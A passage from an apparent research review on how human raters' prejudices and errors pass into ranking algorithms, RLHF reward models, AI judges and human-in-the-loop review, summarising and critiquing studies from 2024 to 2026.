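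A third experiment tested whether a biased ranking makes choices more biased. All 757 participants were white men choosing films in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them ranked by an algorithm trained on hurried choices. The algorithm placed own-group films about eight places higher. Participants favored own-group films by about one percentage point when the order was random and by about four when the algorithm ranked them.

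### The Facebook audits

Between March and October 2020, Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, users reported deciding more carefully about friend suggestions than about reacting to posts. If haste increases prejudice, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

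Participants shared their screens on a video call and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated each post by a person from 1 to 7 for how much they wanted to see it, while a researcher recorded the poster's apparent race. Some participants also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. The audit in India used the same method but defined groups by religion, mainly Hindu and Muslim. The table shows how many places higher the algorithms ranked people from the participant's own group, after adjusting for these ratings.

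| Audit | Participants | Own-group advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, News Feed | 662 | 1.19 places | 0.21 |
| United States, friend suggestions | 436 | −0.24 places | 0.22 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 1.11 places | 0.40 |
| India, friend suggestions | 172 | 0.15 places | 0.35 |

American users wanted to see posts by people of their own race about as much as posts by people of other races, but News Feed ranked posts by people of their own race higher. Sharing the user's race raised a post's rank about 70% as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see it. Posts by friends of the user's own race were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be among the first ten. In India that difference was only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

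For friend suggestions, the American audit rules out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places. The Indian audit is less precise and cannot rule out an advantage of 0.84 places. If the two Indian estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which could be due to chance. The American estimate for friend suggestions also becomes less certain when Agan and colleagues reweight the sample, which was young and about 40% Asian, to match the national population. It is then 0.35 places with a standard error of 0.45, which is just compatible with a bias as large as News Feed's.

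### Other explanations for the difference

Agan and colleagues had no access to Facebook's code, and they acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in ways other than how quickly users choose. The audits also looked only at the order of the first 60 suggestions. A friend-suggestion algorithm could leave people from other groups off the list and still rank those who remain fairly.

The adjustments also differed, because News Feed rankings took account of how much people wanted to see a post, while the friend rankings took account only of how familiar a person was. A user may recognise someone without wanting them as a friend, so the audit cannot show whether the friend rankings matched what users wanted. Adjusting only for familiarity probably didn't hide a large bias in the American rankings, because suggested friends of the user's own race and of other races had almost the same average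 position even before any adjustment.

Participants may also have overstated their interest in posts from other groups because a researcher was listening. But none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race. Agan and colleagues also argue that the same pressure should have distorted the ratings of friend suggestions, where they found no bias. This argument is weak because admitting that a face is unfamiliar is much less embarrassing than admitting a lack of interest in a Black friend's posts.

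Another possible explanation is that people have closer ties with friends of their own race and News Feed ranks close friends higher. Agan and colleagues checked whether relatives explained the result and found that posts by non-relatives of the user's own race still ranked 1.16 places higher. They did not report a similar check for close friends. The audits therefore give good evidence that News Feed in the United States favoured users' own groups beyond their stated wishes, but weaker evidence that haste was the reason.

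### Correcting the ranking

Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see and training a model to predict where clicks differ from their answers. The platform could then use the model to correct everyone's rankings. It wouldn't need to know anyone's race, because the model would learn which kinds of posts get fewer clicks than users' answers would justify.

A platform without such answers could compare quick behaviours with slow ones. Suppose that pausing on a post scores 3 on a scale of how automatic a behaviour is, writing a comment scores 2, and a fully deliberate choice would score 0. If the bias against other groups is six points for pausing and four for commenting, a straight line predicts no bias in a fully deliberate choice. But if the curve flattens, a bias of three points might remain however carefully people choose. As Kleinberg and colleagues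 point out, the designer cannot tell from the data what happens outside the observed range of behaviours, and so needs a psychological model. Even with a correct model, the designer could not tell whether the remaining three points were a prejudice that users regret or a preference they would defend.

### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct for human error while training the reward model. They begin with the standard formula for comparisons, in a version that includes a number β for how reliably people choose the better answer:

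P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

When β is close to zero, the formula treats the choice as little better than a coin toss, so the choice has little effect on the scores. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They call this probability D and set

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

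where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

One of the biases Horter and colleagues studied is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues paired correct answers with biased ones from two sets of such questions, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

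On the larger set, with 2,900 test questions, the original language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the biased comparisons reduced this to 1.8%, and training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. When the simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, the model was correct 1.8% of the time after ordinary training and 53.5% of the time after training with the adjusted β. The adjustment had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

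The improvement depended heavily on how well the judging model could identify each type of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for the four types where it did little better than guess. The method also needs someone to supply some of the right answers. Horter and colleagues used questions with known answers to choose *k* and θ, and 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong.

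Horter and colleagues excluded questions about stereotyping because they regarded it as a social bias rather than a cognitive one, so their results don't show whether the method would work on prejudice. It may not, because a rater who commits the conjunction fallacy gives a wrong answer, whereas choosing the majority candidate from an equally matched pair is not wrong in itself. Fair raters would do it half the time, so prejudice shows only in the overall pattern of choices.

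In the earlier example, raters choose the majority candidate 70% of the time. If a judge treats all of those choices as suspect and gives them a β of 0.1, while choices of the minority candidate keep a β of 1, the best-fitting scores put the minority candidate 1.9 points ahead. The scores are equal only if the suspect choices get a β of about 0.43. The designer can't find that value without already knowing that fair raters would have split evenly.

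Other methods also depend on someone specifying the error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adjusts the weight of individual training comparisons to remove a bias that the designer has chosen in advance. It cites evidence that raters in open datasets prefer the longer answer 56–63% of the time. Some of those longer answers are presumably better, so a designer who removed the whole effect would also remove some real preferences. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that the standard formula also does not distinguish between different reasons why a comparison is hard for raters with limited attention.

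### Who decides what counts as an error?

Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They argue that they do so only where long-established psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for questions like the one about Linda, where the rules of probability determine the answer, but no such rule determines how much a user should want to see a friend's posts.

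Agan and colleagues leave the decision to users by treating their considered answers as correct. That protects people from prejudice they don't endorse, but a user who openly says they don't want posts from Muslims would keep getting a feed without those posts. Considered answers can also depend on who asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

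In hiring, the recruiter's considered opinion should not decide whether the five-point penalty stays, because the applicants are the ones it harms. The Commission for Racial Equality found St George's guilty of discrimination without needing to establish whether the selectors would have defended their prejudice. A designer can likewise remove the penalty without knowing whether the recruiter wanted it. Ignoring the user's wishes in this way could do harm in a social media feed, where a Muslim user may have good reason to want more posts from Muslim friends during Ramadan.

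Leaving the decision to a language model does not remove the problem, because people's judgements shaped that model too. If those people shared the raters' prejudice, the model may give the prejudiced comparisons full weight.

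## Whose judgements language models are trained on

If people's judgements shape a language model, different people should produce different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each participant rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

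All the prompts concerned gender, and some came from collections that researchers had assembled to provoke bad answers. Ali and colleagues used a chatbot that had no safety filters and told it to write some of the answers in character, for example as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The raters therefore saw cruder and more varied material than most chatbot users do. Groups that disagree about such answers may still agree about answers on other subjects, such as recipes or tax forms.

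Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure compares odds, so if a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man has about a 45% chance. By the same conversion, if a liberal has a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a conservative has a 56% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a Black participant has a 59% chance. Toxicity ratings did not differ detectably between Black and White participants or between liberals and conservatives. Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities.

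Raters also disagreed widely within each group. They gave differing scores to about 85% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group. A rater's sex or politics is therefore a poor guide to how that rater will score a particular answer.

### Tuning models on one group's ratings

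Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored the tuned models' answers.

Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models tuned on men's. (The paper's results section gives these gaps as 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5 points.)

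Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. Adding a point to every score in a group would not explain this, because DPO uses only which of two answers got the higher rating. Either the groups ranked the answers differently, or lenient raters gave so many answers the top score that their ratings produced fewer useful comparisons.

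The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. If that standard is closer to White liberals' than to other people's, models tuned on ratings from White or liberal participants will score higher even if every model suits its own raters equally well. Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this can't show whose standard it matches. They could have asked conservative and Black participants to rate the finished models directly.

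Chance may also have affected the gap, since only 138 of the participants were Black. All seven language models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that these two sets of ratings differed, but another 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Ali and colleagues could have estimated the effect of chance by tuning models on two random halves of the White participants. They made 17 tuned versions of each model, but none for this purpose.

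### What happens to disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they turned the toxicity ratings into training data. The table shows how much tuning reduced toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the seven models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
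| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's score for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but part of the effect probably comes from having more data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave about three times as much data as keeping one score per answer. Raters agreed unanimously on only about 15% of the answers, so keeping only those left very little to train on.

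The amount of data cannot fully explain the results, because averaging also leaves one score per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. When three raters choose among five scores, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

The coarser scales came from merging the original five-point scores, and the two-point version also dropped the neutral ratings. The comparison therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

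How Ali and colleagues processed the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The training algorithm also made a large difference. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020. But a model with low toxicity could still represent the raters poorly, since it could be polite while ignoring what a minority of them wanted.

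### Posts about the rater's own group

A rater's identity may matter more when the material is about people like them. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. One language model wrote the posts, and another added a surrounding conversation to many of them. Three of each post's six raters belonged to the group it mentioned, and all six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group.

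Group members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. A filter trained on outsiders' ratings would therefore tend to remove harmless posts about women and leave up harmful posts about Asian people. Some of the harmless posts could come from members of the group, who may use words among themselves that outsiders take for insults.

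Much of this disagreement would probably have occurred even if members and outsiders judged in the same way. Agreement between raters (alpha) was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group. If alpha was 0.35 and 40% of posts were toxic, as in this dataset, a rough calculation suggests that two panels of three people from the same population would reach different majority verdicts on about 24% of posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% total, because chance alone would not make outsiders consistently harsher about one group and more lenient about another.

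Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model to classify posts, using labels from different raters. They tested each version on 669 other posts and counted the group members' verdicts as correct. Without this training, the model was right 64.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.3% with training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% with training on a majority vote of all six raters, and 75.2% with training on members' labels.

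Outsiders' labels thus provided most of the improvement, and mixed panels did almost as well as members alone. The last two figures differ by two posts. The test also favoured the model trained on members' labels, since members set the right answers. It made sense to use their answers because the question was how the post would affect members of the group, which outsiders had to guess. But if members often disagree, a majority of three may not represent the group well.

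### Which opinions get higher rewards

Most users never see the ratings behind a language model, but researchers can test the reward models that some developers publish. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put questions from American opinion surveys to seven open reward models, most of them in 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle then converted the scores into something like a survey result, using the formula

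share of answer c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the answers)

where r(c) is the reward for answer c. The closer these shares came to a group's actual answers, the better the reward model matched that group.

The reward models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models. The average correlation between pairs of models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

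The scoring method could produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing about a yes-or-no question and gives both answers the same reward, so the formula assigns each answer 50%. On Elle's measure, which runs from 0 to 1, this model scores 0.95 for a group split 55 to 45, but only 0.60 for a group split 90 to 10. Such a model would therefore seem to represent divided groups better than united ones. People with extreme political views may well agree with each other more than most groups do, so their low ranking is weak evidence that raters disliked their opinions.

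Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the task is to say who probably planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The reward model Beaver never gave that kind of answer the highest reward, while Pythia 1B tended to give it higher rewards even when the text supplied the answer. On a separate test where such caution wasn't needed, UltraRM consistently gave stereotyped sentences higher rewards, although it had been among the best on the first test. A developer can therefore avoid some stereotypes by choosing another reward model, but a model that does well on one test may do badly on another.

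### The same question in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Elle tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American English. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once with each version of the problem. If the reward depended only on meaning, the two scores would be equal.

Eight of the ten reward models showed a significant average difference between standard English and African American English, but which one scored higher depended on the task. Across all ten models, standard English scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, while African American English scored 0.08 points higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. There was no clear difference on mathematics. All these effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in scores. But individual tokens, the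 words and word fragments that language models process, generally scored higher if they appeared only in African American English or another non-standard dialect.

These results do not show a consistent prejudice against African American English, and their effect on training is uncertain. The test changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. RLHF favours answers that get higher rewards than other answers to the same question, so if a question's dialect lowers the reward for every answer by 0.43 points, their ranking does not change. The dialect would matter if it changed that ranking, or if a developer discarded all conversations with rewards below a fixed cut-off.

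Neither of Elle's audits can show how much of the bias came from raters, because each tested finished reward models, which combine the raters' choices with whatever the underlying language model had learned before. *The Dialect Tax* gives some reason to look at that earlier stage, since nine language models without any preference training already predicted African American English less well than standard English with the same meaning.

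### From raters' choices to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces a bias from raters' choices to the output of software that generates videos from written descriptions. Developers often tune such software with a reward model trained on people's choices between two images.

Cai and colleagues began with two public collections of these choices, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They selected pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and sorted them by activity, such as cooking or driving. Raters more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. These counts are suggestive at best, because tossing a coin for each of 18 activities would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

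The difference was clearer in the reward models. CLIP, the image model they are built on, gave women slightly higher scores. HPSv2.0, a reward model trained on HPDv2, gave men scores 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, gave women scores 0.12 higher. Cai and colleagues then used these and other reward models to tune the same video generator, and prompted it for videos of "a person" of a stated ethnicity doing various things.

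| Reward model used for tuning | Men's average score minus women's | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained on labels favouring men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on labels favouring women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows come from an experiment that isolates the effect of the labels. Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of images matched for activity and ethnicity but differing in gender. They trained one reward model on labels that always favoured the man and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Because the starting model was the same, the labels must have caused the difference between the reward models, which in turn produced the gap between 98% and 65% men in the videos. Real raters are never this one-sided, so the experiment shows that labels can change the output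 but gives little indication of how much ordinary prejudice would change it.

The table also shows that HPSv2.1, which favoured women only slightly, reduced the share of men more than the reward model that strongly favoured women. Something other than the average gender preference must have affected the videos, perhaps the kinds of scene or picture that each reward model scored highly. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a gender-neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing bias. They did not test this, so it is hard to tell how much tuning changes the share of men when the reward has no gender preference.

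The results for race were different. White people were the largest group in the images raters preferred, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but this may only mean that many of the images showed White people. None of the reward models scored White people much higher than other groups, and HPSv2.0 scored them slightly lower.

Yet the videos overwhelmingly showed White people when the description did not mention ethnicity. Cai and colleagues' scores imply a White share of about 89% before tuning and between 87% and 93% afterwards, depending on the reward model. The scores need converting before models can be compared, because they appear to measure each group against an equal split among only the groups that the generator showed. The generator had apparently learned to show mostly White people before tuning, and tuning changed this little. Replacing the raters would therefore probably have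 had little effect on race, although the reward model made a large difference for gender.

### Values that precede the raters

A reward model usually begins as a language model trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this starting point affects the rewards. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary.

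Typically, five of the ten tokens that reward models built on Google's Gemma scored highest were about relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony". None of the ten were about individual achievement or independence. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave high scores to words of both kinds, including "Freedom" and "Opportunity". In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, "Love" scored highest with one Gemma reward model and "Freedom" with a Llama one, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

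To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. The difference in values was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The two became close only after about 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, a clear difference from both Llama and Gemma remained when the starting model was Qwen, a Chinese model.

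The Llama and Gemma language models differed in the same way in the words they were likely to produce, even before anyone had tuned them to follow instructions. The difference probably came from the text and methods of their original training, though the experiment doesn't show which part was responsible. So two developers could hire the same raters, ask the same questions and still end up with reward models that have different values.

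Preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not a prejudice, but a preference of this kind could plausibly put women at a disadvantage. Madera, Hebl and Martin, whom Christian and colleagues cite, found that academic reference letters described women more in terms of relationships and less in terms of achievement than they described men. A reward model that gives higher scores to words about achievement could therefore rate letters about women lower, even if its raters had no preference between the sexes. Christian and colleagues did not test how the reward models treated different groups of people.

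### Separating raters from other causes

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the raters' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on human preferences relied too heavily on features such as an answer's length or vagueness, which were only weakly related to what people preferred. Reward models could also rely too heavily on a feature that reveals someone's group. If raters chose the majority candidate 55% of the time and the reward model predicted 75%, most of the bias would have arisen in training.

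A developer can detect whether a reward model has copied its raters' prejudice by asking the original raters to judge new pairs of answers and comparing their choices with the model's predictions for the same pairs. The pairs should differ only in the feature under study, such as the candidate's name. Otherwise the reward model may be responding to something else that people also care about.

To separate the raters' influence from the starting model's, a developer has to vary both. For example, the developer could train four reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and two groups of raters, and measure how much each one penalizes recommending a minority candidate.

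| | Raters in group 1 | Raters in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model X | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Starting model Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Replacing rater group 1 with group 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty with either starting model, and replacing model X with model Y adds 0.3 with either group. If the bottom right figure were 1.2 instead, the second group's comparisons would add 0.2 to the penalty on X but 0.6 on Y. The two causes would then interact, and there would be no single answer to what share of the bias came from the raters.

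The developer also needs to know how much the results vary by chance. For a rough estimate, the developer could divide one group of raters at random and train a reward model on each half. If the two models produced penalties of 0.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2 between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Ali and colleagues came closest to this design by comparing groups of raters on seven starting models, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not whether the models treated some people worse than others. Cai and colleagues measured the representation of groups and controlled the labels, but the labels were artificial and they used only one starting model. Christian and colleagues varied the starting model and kept the raters' choices the same. These studies show that raters' choices and earlier training can both affect a model, but they don't show how much of the prejudice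 in any commercial chatbot comes from its raters.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

A developer worried about prejudiced raters could ask a language model to make the comparisons, or to check the choices people make. Horter and colleagues used a language model to check people's choices for cognitive biases, but not for stereotyping.

Suvarna and colleagues' data give some idea of how well language models recognise prejudice, because they include the verdicts of the people whom a post might harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched those verdicts on 67.9% of the test posts, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 69.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini on 69.7%. Two tools made specifically to detect harmful content did worse, with OpenAI's moderation service matching on 63.6% and Google's Perspective on 58.6%. About 60% of the posts in the dataset were not toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have done about as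 well as Perspective.

Human outsiders agreed with group members on only 72.5% of posts in the full dataset, so the best AI judges came close to a panel of three outsiders. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Accuracy varied widely between groups. GPT-4o agreed with Muslim raters on 75% of posts about Muslims, but with Latino raters on only 60% of posts about Latino people. The test contained fewer than a hundred posts about most groups, so the exact gap is uncertain. But a developer who checked only the overall accuracy would not know that the model might be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

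Cai and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they used AI judges to identify the people in their videos. Single models gave unstable results and sometimes listed attributes that were not there, so they took a vote among three. The vote matched the human majority on gender in 99% of videos but on ethnicity in only 83%. Limiting the analysis to videos where the human and AI labels matched did not significantly change the measured biases.

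Voting helps only when judges make different mistakes. AI judges built on the same language model are likely to share mistakes, and Christian and colleagues' results suggest that separate preference training may not remove them. Using models from several companies should help, but many models are trained on similar text. The seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* came from different projects but ranked social groups in a similar order.

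A developer might try to imitate a diverse panel by telling one AI judge to answer as a woman, then as a conservative, and so on. When Elle tried three ways of giving reward models such instructions, the scores changed only slightly, and most of the models matched a group's opinions better without the instructions. Chatbots may follow such instructions more readily, but a developer would still need answers from real members of each group to check the imitation.

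AI judges may also assess some people's writing less accurately. In Elle's tests of language models on reasoning problems, accuracy was about three percentage points lower when the problems were in African American English. Random spelling errors and other distortions of the standard version lowered it by about one point at most. A judge that misunderstands a question may reward the wrong answer, so users who write in that dialect could get a worse chatbot even if the judge has no preference between dialects.

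AI judges are easy to test for prejudice. A developer can show a judge thousands of pairs of job applications, then show it the same pairs with only the applicants' names changed, and the judge will have no memory of the first set. Human raters would soon notice the repetition and might change their answers. However, the test finds only the prejudices the developer thinks to look for. A judge unaffected by names may still be influenced by a school, a neighbourhood or a turn of phrase.

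## How users and human reviewers are changed by the system they correct

A developer can also have a person check a system's outputs while it is in use, as British police do with possible facial recognition matches. This reviewer is often called a human in the loop. The check works best if the reviewer and the system make different mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of innocent people, and a reviewer working alone would also wrongly flag 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of innocent people will be flagged by both. But if the reviewer sees the system's answer first and accepts 60% of its wrong flags, that figure rises to 6%. A developer who then trains the system on the reviewer's decisions treats some of the system's own mistakes as human judgements.

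### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a small bias from people to a system and on to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets.

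The network exaggerated the participants' bias because their judgements were noisy, with only 63% correct. When Glickman and Sharot used correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", the network's bias was also three percentage points. When they used random labels with the same 53% share, the network classified every set as more sad, because the faces didn't help to predict the labels and the more common answer was always the best guess. Random errors cancel out in an average score, but when a system must answer yes or no, noisy labels give it less evidence to outweigh a small bias.

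Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then did 300 trials with the network. On each trial they gave an answer, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Even their first answers became more biased over time. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 56.3% when working with the network, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, large by the usual standards of psychology.

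Glickman and Sharot repeated this stage with answers from human partners, and misled some participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
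| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Human | Human | No significant change | No significant change | 11% |

The human partners answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time, so participants had less bias to learn from them than from the network. Comparing the top and bottom rows therefore doesn't show that people learn more readily from machines. Comparing the top two rows gives better evidence, because the same network gave the answers in both and only the label differed.

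In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate the percentage of moving dots that were going to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, and another was about 25 points too high on average. Working with the biased algorithm raised people's own average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. Working with the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but were larger in follow-up experiments in which 50 people worked with a single algorithm for longer. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had about the same influence. A reviewer's belief that a system has not influenced them is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't.

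Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, saw some of these pictures for a second and a half at a time, and then chose again. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long such effects last.

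### When corrections become training data

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but in their main experiment they did not train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Whether a bias grows or fades over several rounds depends on how strongly reviewers follow the system and how much training exaggerates the judgments they record.

Let *h* be the reviewers' bias when they work alone, *s* the system's bias, and *w* how far reviewers move towards the system, from 0 for not at all to 1 for complete agreement. If training multiplies the bias in the records by *a*, then

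next system's bias = a × [(1 − w)h + ws]

Suppose the reviewers have no bias of their own, the system's bias is 10 points, and w = 0.4. The records will have a bias of 4 points. If training reproduces this exactly (a = 1), the next system's bias will be 4 points and the one after that 1.6, so review gradually removes the bias. If training triples the bias (a = 3), the next system's will be 12 points, and it will keep growing. With unbiased reviewers, the bias grows whenever a × w is more than 1.

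In the faces experiment, the network multiplied the bias by about five, and people moved about 40% of the way towards it, so a × w was about 2. A second network would have learned from judgements with a bias of about six points instead of three. It might not have multiplied that bias by five, since the exaggeration depends on how noisy the judgements are.

Reviewers' own bias keeps the system biased even when a × w is below 1. If h = 2, a = 1.5 and w = 0.4, the system's bias settles at 4.5 points, more than twice the reviewers' own.

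A common safeguard is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's output. This stops them copying that particular answer, but the participants in the faces experiment also answered first and still became more biased. A developer would get a more independent check by giving a random sample of cases to people who have not been using the system.

### Reviewing a biased shortlist

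In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racial bias in hiring recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

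The recommendations came from a simulated AI. In the "moderate" condition, it favoured either white candidates or the other group as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a separate test. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
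|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People copied the moderate bias almost exactly, in both directions, and resisted completely one-sided recommendations only slightly. The results for one-sided recommendations on low-status jobs were similar, at 85% and 14%. Participants who said the recommendations were poor still followed those that favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

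The candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and participants who thought its recommendations were at all informative had a reason to use them as a tiebreaker. Each participant also saw only one shortlist at each level of bias, which isn't enough to reveal a moderate bias. The experiment shows that reviewing decisions one at a time does little to stop this kind of prejudice, but not that reviewers would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. Professional recruiters might also do better than these participants, many of whom had little hiring experience.

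*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. On a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. Their judgement may have helped because they did not start from a machine's shortlist. Incentives may also help. In two experiments reported in *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan reduced bias by rewarding people for finding and correcting biased predictions.

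Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the CVs. The test appeared to make them select candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### People who know they are training an AI

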